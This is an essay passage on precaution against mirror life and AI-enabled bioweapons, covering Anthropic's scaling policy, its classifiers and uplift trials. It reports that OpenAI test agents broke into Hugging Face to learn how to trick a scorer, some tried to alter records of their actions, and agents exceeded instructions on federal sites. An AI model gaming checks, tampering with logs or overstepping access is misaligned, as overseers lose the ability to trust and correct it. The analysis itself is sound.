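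Outside the body, mirror bacteria would be immune to the viruses that infect ordinary bacteria. Many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to eat them, and most natural antibiotics might not work on them. Their one serious disadvantage would be that much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for them. Adamala and colleagues think they could live on simple nutrients that have no handedness, as many common bacteria can. Nobody has shown how well they would compete on that diet.

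### The warning of December 2024

The 38 authors came from ten countries and included the Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter, and George Church, who had proposed universal DNA screening twenty years earlier. Unlike the molecular biologists at Asilomar in 1975, who had consulted few experts on infection, this group included immunologists, ecologists, plant scientists and evolutionary biologists. Most of its members were initially sceptical that mirror bacteria could pose a major risk.

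They ended up "deeply concerned about the plausibility of widespread harm." They could not rule out lethal infections across a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They concluded that, unless compelling evidence showed otherwise, nobody should create mirror organisms and funders should refuse to support attempts.

They did not exempt organisms with built-in safeguards. A bacterium that depends on a nutrient found only in laboratories might evolve to live without it, and accidents happen even in the best laboratories. Once a safe version existed, others could remove its safeguards or repeat the method without them. In its 300-page technical report, the group considered releasing mirror viruses to attack mirror bacteria in the wild but, in a passage Hanks quotes, found "little realistic prospect of averting these large and irreversible harms" that way. In *The Dangers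 of Mirrored Life*, McCarty and Moorhouse accept that the risks are uncertain but conclude that "it is best not to find out."

Adamala and colleagues judged that the capability was probably at least a decade away and would require major technical advances. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* gives an estimate of 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars, which is a lot of money for a university laboratory but not for a government.

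The warning came early relative to the capability, but the idea behind it was old. Smith (2025), *Opening remarks*, a set of workshop slides, quotes a 1992 letter to *Science* which said that mirror life would be immune to attack from normal life, and that its makers should consider the matter "in detail before getting started." Even so, in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants that aimed to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*. The European Union and China have also funded mirror-life projects, according to Ireland (2026), *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*.

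The central worry was in print in a leading journal for 32 years before the field acted on it. The delay seems to have done no damage, because nobody came close to building mirror life. With a technology that was easier to build, the same delay might have been fatal.

### Meetings, reviews and a footnote

According to ORF Middle East, mirror life came up at the Asilomar anniversary meeting in February 2025, and the Institut Pasteur, the US National Academies and the University of Manchester hosted discussions of it over the following year. A draft report by UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells, which UNESCO cannot enforce. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, and that further progress could make it cheaper and accessible to more people.

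The warning has had somewhat less independent scrutiny than the number of meetings suggests. Eleven of the 38 authors advise the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that promotes discussion of the risks. The fund asked the National Academies to hold their workshop, joined the Institut Pasteur in hosting another, and helped pay for one described in the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'*. Critics spoke at the National Academies workshop, and the fund can hardly be blamed for paying for a debate that nobody else was organising. Still, a full risk assessment by people who had no part in the original one would be reassuring.

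The United States introduced a binding rule in July 2026, 19 months after the warning. The rule is part of the U.S. Government policy that bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Mirror organisms appear only in its footnotes, which count creating them as a way of making a biological agent more harmful. The policy, including the ban, does not bind institutions that take no federal money.

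The policy also doesn't name any of the steps that lead to a mirror organism. It requires independent review of projects with the potential to produce a banned result, but its definition of potential excludes results that experts consider technically possible but highly unlikely. So nearly all current work on mirror molecules probably doesn't need this review. As the science advances and a mirror cell becomes more likely, more projects could need review even if the rule stays the same.

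### Which steps to restrict

Research on mirror molecules has practical uses. According to the American Society for Microbiology's *Mirror Bacteria*, the body's enzymes quickly break down many ordinary drugs made from proteins or their fragments but struggle with mirror versions, which could therefore last longer. Mirror molecules may also provoke fewer immune reactions. These properties would help patients, but they also make mirror organisms frightening.

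A separate group of biologists is trying to build ordinary cells from non-living parts, mainly to understand how cells work. If they succeed, and if chemists can make mirror versions of all the parts, somebody could combine the two advances to build a mirror cell, even if neither group had mirror life in mind.

Adamala and colleagues proposed not making either a mirror genome or a full set of the mirror proteins a cell needs. They also suggested monitoring purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA. They wanted no new restrictions on making individual mirror molecules for research or medicine, and said most work on synthetic cells should continue.

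Two of the signatories, Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, were not satisfied with the warning. They had belonged for years to a small discussion group with a philosopher, a social ethicist and a bioethicist. In their paper *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, the five agree that nobody should create mirror bacteria but call the warning "strong but incomplete." They fear that some readers will think it permits everything up to the point where building a mirror cell is almost trivial, while others will think it forbids any research that might one day help build one. The second reading has no natural limit, since all biochemistry might help. The complaint is a little unfair, because the warning names two components to avoid and exempts a good deal of other work. But it gives little guidance about the wide range of work between making one mirror protein and making a complete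 set.

The most important thing in that gap is the mirror ribosome. A ribosome is the molecular machine that builds a cell's proteins, and a mirror cell could not live without a mirror version. According to Devaraj and colleagues, one laboratory has already made parts of one. They look for lines that people can't cross without noticing and that mark a difference worth caring about, like the line between editing a patient's cells and editing an embryo. They discuss five candidates:

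| Where research would stop | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone builds an ordinary ribosome from scratch | Leaves a long distance to mirror life | Blocks useful research that involves no mirror molecules |
| Before anyone builds a mirror ribosome | Crossing it would be obvious, and work on other mirror parts could go on | Gives up a promising way to make mirror drugs |
| Before anyone encloses mirror machinery in a membrane or cell wall | Without an enclosure there is no cell | A living cell would be close, and investors might want to continue |
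| Before any mirror cell can reproduce | The danger comes from growth, not from a single cell | Scientists would have little reason to build such a cell unless they meant to go further |
| Before any mirror cell can reproduce outside a laboratory | Allows the most research | Safeguards can fail, and other people can remove them |

The last rows show that even the final step is less sharp than it looks. A mirror cell that cannot divide is alive only in a limited sense, and one that needs constant care in a laboratory is much less dangerous than one that can live in soil. Devaraj and colleagues suggest that building a mirror ribosome could be the forbidden step for now, though they do not insist on any of the five lines.

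Chemists who work on mirror molecules spoke at the September 2025 workshop, which the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises. Philip Dawson said that mirror molecules offer significant benefits and carry few risks. Several speakers pointed out that some amino acids and sugars of the "wrong" handedness already occur in nature. Joel Schneider asked how quickly a mirror ribosome would lead to an organism that can copy itself, and noted that significant technical hurdles might remain. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist, thought a mirror ribosome might be a red line because it could provide a workable route to self-replication.

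The chemists also had reason to worry about careless wording. Alta Charo, a law professor, reminded the workshop that bans on human cloning in the 1990s often covered laboratory work that had nothing to do with making babies. Michael Imperiale, who had advised the US government on the bird-flu experiments of 2011, said that during the COVID-19 pandemic people had stopped distinguishing between kinds of gain-of-function research. He wanted scientists to distinguish "mirror biology", meaning the molecules, from "mirror life".

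Their case is convincing for individual molecules, which can't reproduce and which chemists can make without a living mirror cell. It is weaker for the ribosome. How much we would lose by banning mirror ribosomes depends on how well chemists can make long mirror proteins by other means, and the risk of allowing mirror ribosomes depends on obstacles that nobody has yet tried to overcome.

### Why restraint was cheap

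Scientists could reject mirror cells so early largely because hardly anyone stood to lose by it. No company's product or treatment that patients were waiting for depended on them. Mirror bacteria might one day have made mirror drugs, but other methods can make the same molecules. The farmers who used growth promoters and the parents who wanted Elevidys for their sons had far more to lose.

Few laboratories had the skills to attempt a mirror cell, and some of their leaders signed the warning. These leaders were giving up an ambition of their own, so they were hard to dismiss as outsiders who misunderstood the science. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* later reported its authors' belief that nobody was still actively trying to create mirror bacteria. At Asilomar, by contrast, most participants wanted to get on with their experiments, and the full moratorium lasted only months.

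Low commercial stakes are less of a deterrent to people with other motives. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) point out that some people may reject the warnings, believe they can control the risk, or want a weapon. They recommend that the United States work openly with China and commit to not developing mirror life, even if it suspects others of doing so. They argue that secrecy could start the race that everyone should want to avoid.

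The stakes are also higher for the precursors, and they will probably grow. If mirror ribosomes became the standard way to make a profitable class of drugs, a ban on them would face the same resistance as any other attempt to restrict an established industry. Collingridge's dilemma applies here too, because a line at the ribosome would be easiest to draw now, when scientists know least about whether they need it.

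### An argument that no harm has tested

If the warning is right, waiting for visible harm would be useless. Kalra and colleagues write that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds, and that there are few reliable early warning signs. RAND says the "usual playbook" of watching a technology and managing its harms "does not apply." The first mirror cell might well be feeble, which would leave some time before anyone made a robust one. But a feeble cell would do no damage, so it would give governments little new reason to act.

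It is still unclear whether the warning is right. Speakers at the National Academies workshop disagreed about how dangerous mirror cells would be in nature, and Karl Thompson noted that significant evidence was lacking. Nobody knows whether mirror cells could find enough food, which predators might come to eat them, or how quickly an immune system would respond to them. Biologists base their intuitions on organisms that survived, though the fossil record contains many that went extinct. In 1975 the experts also imagined dangerous new microbes, and later evidence suggested that they had greatly overestimated the risk.

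Researchers can safely reduce some of this uncertainty by exposing animals or laboratory-grown tissue to mirror molecules and measuring the immune response, without making anything that reproduces. Better detection would also help, and *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports a possible method. It might help inspectors enforce a ban, though finding mirror bacteria in the wild would probably mean the ban had already failed.

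A ban on mirror cells can be sensible even if the danger is unlikely. In the earlier inequality, *p* × *q* × *K* > *C*, the chance *q* that a later response would come too late is close to 1. Suppose, for illustration, that the harm *K* would be 10,000 times the lost benefits *C*. The ban is then worthwhile if the chance of harm *p* is greater than one in 10,000. If banning mirror ribosomes as well would give up 50 times as much benefit, it would have to lower the chance of disaster by a further half a percentage point to be worthwhile. Someone could accept the ban on cells and reasonably doubt that adding ribosomes would reduce the risk that much.

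Adamala and colleagues say they would reconsider if compelling evidence showed that mirror life was not extraordinarily dangerous, but their article doesn't specify what evidence would be enough. Charo saw the same problem in the 2015 summit on gene editing, and said that a moratorium without criteria for ending it is a veiled prohibition. That may be acceptable for mirror cells, because the ban gives up so little. A ban on mirror ribosomes would need clearer conditions for lifting it, since the people giving up useful research would want to know what could change the decision.

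## AI and biological weapons: thresholds that proved hard to read

The scientists who warned against mirror life did not specify what evidence would change their minds. Some AI developers have tried to be more exact about when they would restrict their own models. They make if-then commitments, in which they name a level of ability, called a capability threshold, and promise to have stronger safeguards ready for any model that reaches it.

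The threshold for biological weapons has been tested most thoroughly. An AI model that explains textbook virology adds little to what a library offers. One that could guide an amateur through months of failed experiments would be far more dangerous, and each new model falls somewhere between the two.

### Replacing public alarm with tests

An if-then commitment is still a way of waiting, since the developer keeps building more capable models until one reaches the threshold. But the developer's own staff have to notice the danger, and they are supposed to act on a test result before anyone is harmed or the public takes an interest. British ministers, by contrast, restricted farm antibiotics only after infants had died and the BBC had taken up the story. In the earlier timing model, tests lower *W*, the level at which somebody notices the danger, and safeguards built in advance shorten the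 response time *R*.

An if-then rule works only if the tests detect the dangerous ability before someone misuses it and the company keeps a promise that may cost it money. The gene therapy trial in which Jesse Gelsinger died also had an if-then rule. The researchers were supposed to stop the trial after a single severe reaction, and the FDA alleged that they continued.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the ordinary level. ASL-3 was mainly meant to stop people with modest skills and resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left the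 higher levels largely undefined until it could see what they would involve. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

Anthropic also hoped that if one of its models reached a threshold, it would have evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. The thresholds were supposed to provide a warning without anyone getting hurt.

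### The safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards, although it had not established that the model crossed the capability threshold for them. Anthropic said it could no longer confidently rule out, because of the model's test results, that Opus 4 would help people with basic scientific training to develop biological weapons. Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had required a positive case that a model was well short of the threshold, so any serious doubt counted in favour of the safeguards.

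One reason for doubt was a trial that Anthropic described again in its first full risk report, in February 2026. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans. The internet-only group scored 25 percent on average and the Claude group scored 63 percent. The ratio between the two scores was 2.53, below the threshold of 2.8 that Anthropic had set.

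The trial was too small to show which side of the threshold the model was on. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports 8 to 10 people in each group. Anthropic gave the 63 percent score a margin of 13 percentage points, so even if the internet group's score were exact, the true ratio could be anywhere from 2.0 to 3.0. Every participant also made critical errors, so it isn't obvious that the better plans were much closer to working.

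The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that read what users ask and what Claude answers, and block dangerous exchanges as they happen. Anthropic also tightened security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and offered up to $45,000 to anyone who found a general way past the classifiers. It had published plans for these safeguards in October 2024, seven months before it needed them, according to its running history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). Few of the regulators in the earlier cases had a response ready before they needed one.

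Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The company argued that few employees were capable of stealing the model, and that attackers were more likely to trick the public version into helping them. That argument has some merit, but the timing shows how easily a company can adjust a standard it both writes and has to meet.

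OpenAI and Google had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and they ran into the same difficulty that summer. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that could use a computer to carry out tasks. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, but it treated the model as having "High" capability in biology, the level meant for models that can, and turned on the matching safeguards. In August Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for the same kind of risk. Google sets this level below the actual threshold so that staff have time to investigate and prepare before a model reaches the threshold.

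Within about three months, three competitors had each taken precautions against a danger that none of them could demonstrate. That counts in favour of if-then commitments, because in most of the earlier cases people who lacked proof of harm failed to get precautions adopted.

### What the tests could show

Anthropic's February 2026 report compares models that it kept under ordinary safeguards with its more capable ones. Where it had not run a test on its newest model, or an older model had done better, it gave the older model's result:

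| Test | Best result under ASL-2 | Best result under ASL-3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, relative to the internet-only group | 1.70 times | 2.53 times | Threshold of 2.8 times |
| One of two long virology tasks | 0.635 | 0.912 | Threshold of 0.8 |
| Virology questions with images | 39.7% | 48.3% | Experts scored 22.1% |
| Four tests of routine laboratory knowledge | Near or below human level | Above human level on all four | Human scores |

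The tests gave conflicting results. The stronger models crossed the threshold on the virology task but not in the planning trial, and even the weaker models beat experts on the questions with images. It has become hard to rule out a risk from models that pass nearly every quick test, but a high exam score doesn't show that a model could help a real person carry out a project lasting months.

Early trials with human participants found little evidence that AI models help people plan biological attacks. In a study that OpenAI published in January 2024, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students worked on tasks related to creating a biological threat, some with GPT-4 and some with only the internet. Accuracy was higher with GPT-4 by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. In a RAND study published the same month,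 small teams spent up to seven weeks planning an attack, and the plans made with AI models were about as workable as those made without them.

Two trials from early 2026 reached very different results with newer models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, researchers from companies and nonprofits that test AI models gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with AI also did better than experts without it on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

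The other trial took place in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that the research organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models between June and August 2025. Their tasks stood in for the steps of making a virus from DNA. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. People with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and the researchers estimated from pooled results that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

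The most natural reading of the two trials is that models in 2025 helped novices a great deal with knowledge but only a little with hands-on laboratory work. But the laboratory trial can't rule out a substantial effect, because only nine of 153 people succeeded, and with so few successes even a doubling of the success rate could easily go unnoticed.

Experts also disagree about how much manual skill matters. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that developers have given false reassurance by relying too heavily on manual skill as a barrier. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and to past efforts to write down the steps for producing viruses. The Norwegian case shows that one determined person can learn difficult practical work from instructions. It is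 weaker evidence about viruses, which pose different problems. The laboratory trial tested those more directly, though its volunteers may have been less determined than a terrorist.

The larger trials also take too long to keep up with new models. The laboratory work began in June 2025, and by the time the results came out in February 2026, Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. If danger doubles every six months, as in the earlier illustration, it grows about 2.5-fold in those eight months. Anthropic did not repeat its own planning trial on Opus 4.6 because it reserves such expensive trials for weaker models that might need only ordinary safeguards. This is a sensible use of money if the strongest models get stricter safeguards anyway, but it leaves less direct evidence about the models that matter most.

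### The "zone of ambiguity"

When Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, it wrote that thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" and gave biology as its example of a "zone of ambiguity" (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not enough to argue strongly that it was high. An extensive laboratory trial that Anthropic supported did not settle the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial finished.

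A threshold was meant to trigger a company's own safeguards and to persuade others to act, which require different standards of proof. A company can switch on its safeguards as soon as it can't rule out danger, but to persuade a rival or a government to accept the burden of doing the same, it usually has to show that the danger is real. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous, and nine months later it still could not show that the danger was real.

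Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) kept the existing biological safeguards and changed most of what surrounded them:

- Anthropic separated what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter demands, such as protecting models from well-resourced attackers, are now mainly recommendations.
- It no longer promises to pause regardless of what competitors do. It will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. It can still choose to pause in other circumstances.
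- It must publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it can revise, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023 and now works at Anthropic, led the rewriting and has defended it at length. He thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that companies would reach early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough to convince everyone else. The higher safety levels would have required defences against state-backed attackers, and he sees no plausible way to build those quickly without stopping development, perhaps for years. If Anthropic stopped alone, he expects that rivals would use the pause to get ahead and that most people would think it was raising a false alarm.

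Karnofsky also writes that under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to stop or slow down, with little benefit to the public. This put him under enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure before it did.

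Critics reply that Anthropic dropped its most demanding promise just as it was about to become burdensome. Outsiders can place little reliance on a commitment that a company can rewrite when it starts to restrict what the company does. GovAI worries that rivals will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The new conditions for delay also look hard to meet, and Anthropic concedes that it will often not know enough about its competitors to tell whether those conditions apply.

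Karnofsky is probably right that the old promise would not have held once models reached the higher thresholds. His account of the pressure is also believable, since it doesn't flatter the company. But it is at least as good an argument for a different remedy, letting someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Version 3.0 requires outside review only for models far more capable than those of early 2026. Anthropic tried such a review before it was required, on the part of its February report about AI that automates research. The reviewer, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded that the report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk, and criticised the rigour of the analysis. Nobody has published a comparable review of the biological section.

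### Moving the threshold

Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by the summer. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, contains a new definition of the second biological threshold, which concerns weapons unlike any that exist. In version 3.0, a model reached this threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources. Since May 2026, it has had to "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise, meaning that a well-funded team could use it to do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists.

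The change makes the threshold harder to reach in one respect but easier in another, because the new wording includes weapons that might do about as much damage as COVID-19. Version 3.0 covered only those that might do far more. The new definition is also more specific, so two people looking at the same evidence should be more likely to agree.

But the change in definition affected the verdict. In February Anthropic judged that its models could not significantly help such teams. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, applies the new definition. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company now accepts that its models may provide significant uplift to relevant threat actors but finds that they don't meet the new threshold. Under the February wording, Anthropic might have had to conclude that its models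 had crossed the threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new version considers only whether a model can replace scarce experts and ignores other ways it might help.

Companies can have good reasons to redefine a threshold as people learn more about a danger, and the biologists at Asilomar also expected to revise their rankings. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a new definition is better or only more convenient, particularly when the company publishes it as its models approach the old threshold.

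### Safeguards that were switched off

The August report also revealed that the ASL-3 classifiers had not covered all traffic. Anthropic pays outside contractors to talk to its models and rate their answers for training. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any of these conversations. About 50,000 people had access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of these vendors could not have screened out even an unsophisticated attacker. A software setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so nothing alerted the staff.

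Anthropic later used another Claude model to search the transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the others came from people whose job was to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and a sample of the rest, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the danger in practice. It still raised its estimate of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", and wrote that similar problems it did not know about had become more likely.

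The response to the threshold took effect for ordinary customers on the day Anthropic released Opus 4, but for the contractors it took eleven more months. Anthropic's own assessment of its safeguards in February ran to dozens of pages but did not cover this route, an omission that an outside inspector might have caught. Since April 2026 the trust that helps to oversee Anthropic has been able to demand an outside review, but it had not done so by August. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed the failure in detail and encouraged other developers to look for the same gap, though none had published anything comparable by mid-August.

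The classifiers have also hindered people with no bad intentions. Harmful and useful biology overlap. Anthropic's example is captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by studying a snake venom. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company began blocking about 85 percent fewer biology requests on that model. It still blocked sensitive work in virology and toxicology. If Anthropic was right that it could safely allow all the requests it stopped blocking, most of the earlier blocks had hindered harmless work.

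### What the commitments achieved

No biological catastrophe involving AI is known, and three leading developers had safeguards in place before one could happen. This response was unusually early compared with the previous cases. Growth promoters stayed in American animal feed for decades after the first warnings, and DNA suppliers screened voluntarily for about twenty years. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without the policy, because the work required many teams with other priorities to cooperate. He was in a position to know, though he also helped design the policy.

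It is much harder to tell whether the safeguards have prevented an attack. Some people seem to be trying to misuse the models. Anthropic (2026) listed biological misuse among the activities it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) describes research that could have led to biological weapons. But the contractors' unfiltered access led to no known harm, and the laboratory trial suggests that most novices would have failed with or without help. As with recombinant DNA, there may have been no disaster because people averted it or because the danger was small to begin with. The safeguards also cover only the models of companies that use them, and anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters.

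The thresholds did less to produce agreement. Some laws, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, now lead developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. These are what Casper and colleagues call process rules, and the voluntary policies helped shape them. The laws mostly let each company set its own thresholds and decide what to do when it reaches them. In the United States, Anthropic found that safety had yet to gain much support at the federal level, and it concluded that governments would not start to act just because AI had crossed a threshold.

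A law could avoid part of the problem by copying the test of May 2025. Developers would then need safeguards unless they could show that a model fell below the threshold, and nobody would have to prove that it was dangerous. Anthropic (2026) proposed something similar in June, with developers testing for a defined set of catastrophic risks, showing how they had reduced them, and answering to a government agency with the power to act on the results. Such a law would sometimes impose safeguards on models that turned out to be harmless, much as the classifiers burdened ordinary biologists. The agency's staff would also have to judge the evidence faster than companies replace their models, which the developers themselves have not yet managed.

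## The 2026 agent incident and the calls to slow AI development

Developers had hoped that capability thresholds would persuade competitors and governments to act before anything went wrong, but an accident in 2026 seems to have persuaded more people than the test results had. In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little or no help, when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. By the end of November, the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic wanted limits on AI development, but every limit either company had accepted since the attack was voluntary.

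### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit software weaknesses. It had relaxed the safeguards that protect its public products and meant the agents to work separately, without internet access. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 1,200 agents instead exchanged some 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

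The figures for agents and messages come from an investigation by Redwood Research and METR, the nonprofit that had reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. The investigators found that the agents could produce answers to the test before they attacked. Judging by their written reasoning, the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. Some agents also tried to alter the records of their own actions. The break-in was unnecessary even for cheating, because OpenAI's scorer did not make the check that the agents were trying to get around.

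The damage was small. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, but nobody was hurt and OpenAI's customers were unaffected. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world. OpenAI expects many other models, including ones anyone can download, to reach comparable abilities soon.

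The cause was also unusually clear. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days after Hugging Face announced it, whereas experts took about thirty years to agree that people had probably released the 1977 influenza virus.

But OpenAI could have known much sooner. Its agents had begun leaving each other messages in May, and late that month an internal team noticed both the messages and some forbidden internet access. When the agents' activity knocked out an internal system in early July, the leaders who handled the problem did not understand what the messages meant, and testing resumed. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer concerned about its own data, and did not discover until 20 July that its agents were responsible.

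Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. As in the trial that killed Jesse Gelsinger, work continued even though some people had seen warnings. METR and Redwood examined only the week from 7 to 13 July, as OpenAI had asked, so the account of what happened before and after comes largely from the company.

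### The government's order in June

A month before the attack, the US government had shown how quickly it could restrict an AI model. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that lets federal agencies examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Developers take part voluntarily (Newsday, 2026). Ten days later the government used a binding export-control directive to bar all foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

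Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no details of the security concern. The company believed officials had learned of a way to bypass some of Fable's safeguards, but said the demonstration it had seen exposed only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted them to follow a transparent legal process. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases.

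The Commerce Department revoked the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). By then Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, as The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports. The government had also asked OpenAI to offer its GPT-5.6 model only to vetted partners, according to DW.

The government imposed a binding rule within hours and kept it for 18 days, on evidence that Anthropic disputed. But the directive restricted who could use the models, not how the company developed or tested them. A ban on releases would not have stopped the July attack, because the model that did most to drive it was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

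### The response from July to November

| Date in 2026 | Step | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive order on examining advanced models before release | Voluntary for developers |
| 12–30 June | Directive on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | **Binding**, then revoked |
| July | OpenAI pauses training of its most advanced models | Voluntary |
| 28 July | AI company employees publish the "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Request to the US government |
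| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood publish reports on the attack | None, since they impose no restriction |
| September | Anthropic's chief executive calls for slower progress and promises access for outside evaluators | Voluntary |
| 25–26 September | OpenAI pauses training again | Voluntary |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | "Morally binding", with no new legal requirements |
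| 30 November | Anthropic announces a training delay of at least six weeks | Voluntary |
| 30 November | OpenAI proposes shared limits on superintelligence | Proposal |

The only binding rule in the table ended eight days before the attack began, and five months have passed without a new one. That is not slow by the standards of biotechnology. The first binding rule on recombinant DNA took 20 months, which was among the fastest responses in the earlier cases. Whether five months is slow for AI depends on how fast the danger is growing.

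More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed the July letter, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) stresses that they wanted the option to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown. This allowed people to sign even if they thought a slowdown was premature. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. A rough count made when the letter had been public for less than a day put the signatories at about 4 percent of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

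Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, found the letter too timid. He said that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, somebody would close it at once.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why the signatories turned to the government. Each company might accept a slower pace if its competitors did too, but any company that slowed alone would fall behind. OpenAI had already slowed alone to some extent. It paused training after the July attack, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had moved resources to safety. It paused again in late September, after finding that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on several federal websites during the summer. In *OpenAI pauses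 training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), the company says it expects to "hit pause" again as other problems emerge. These pauses suggest that a company can stop for a few weeks despite competition, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it could stop for a year.

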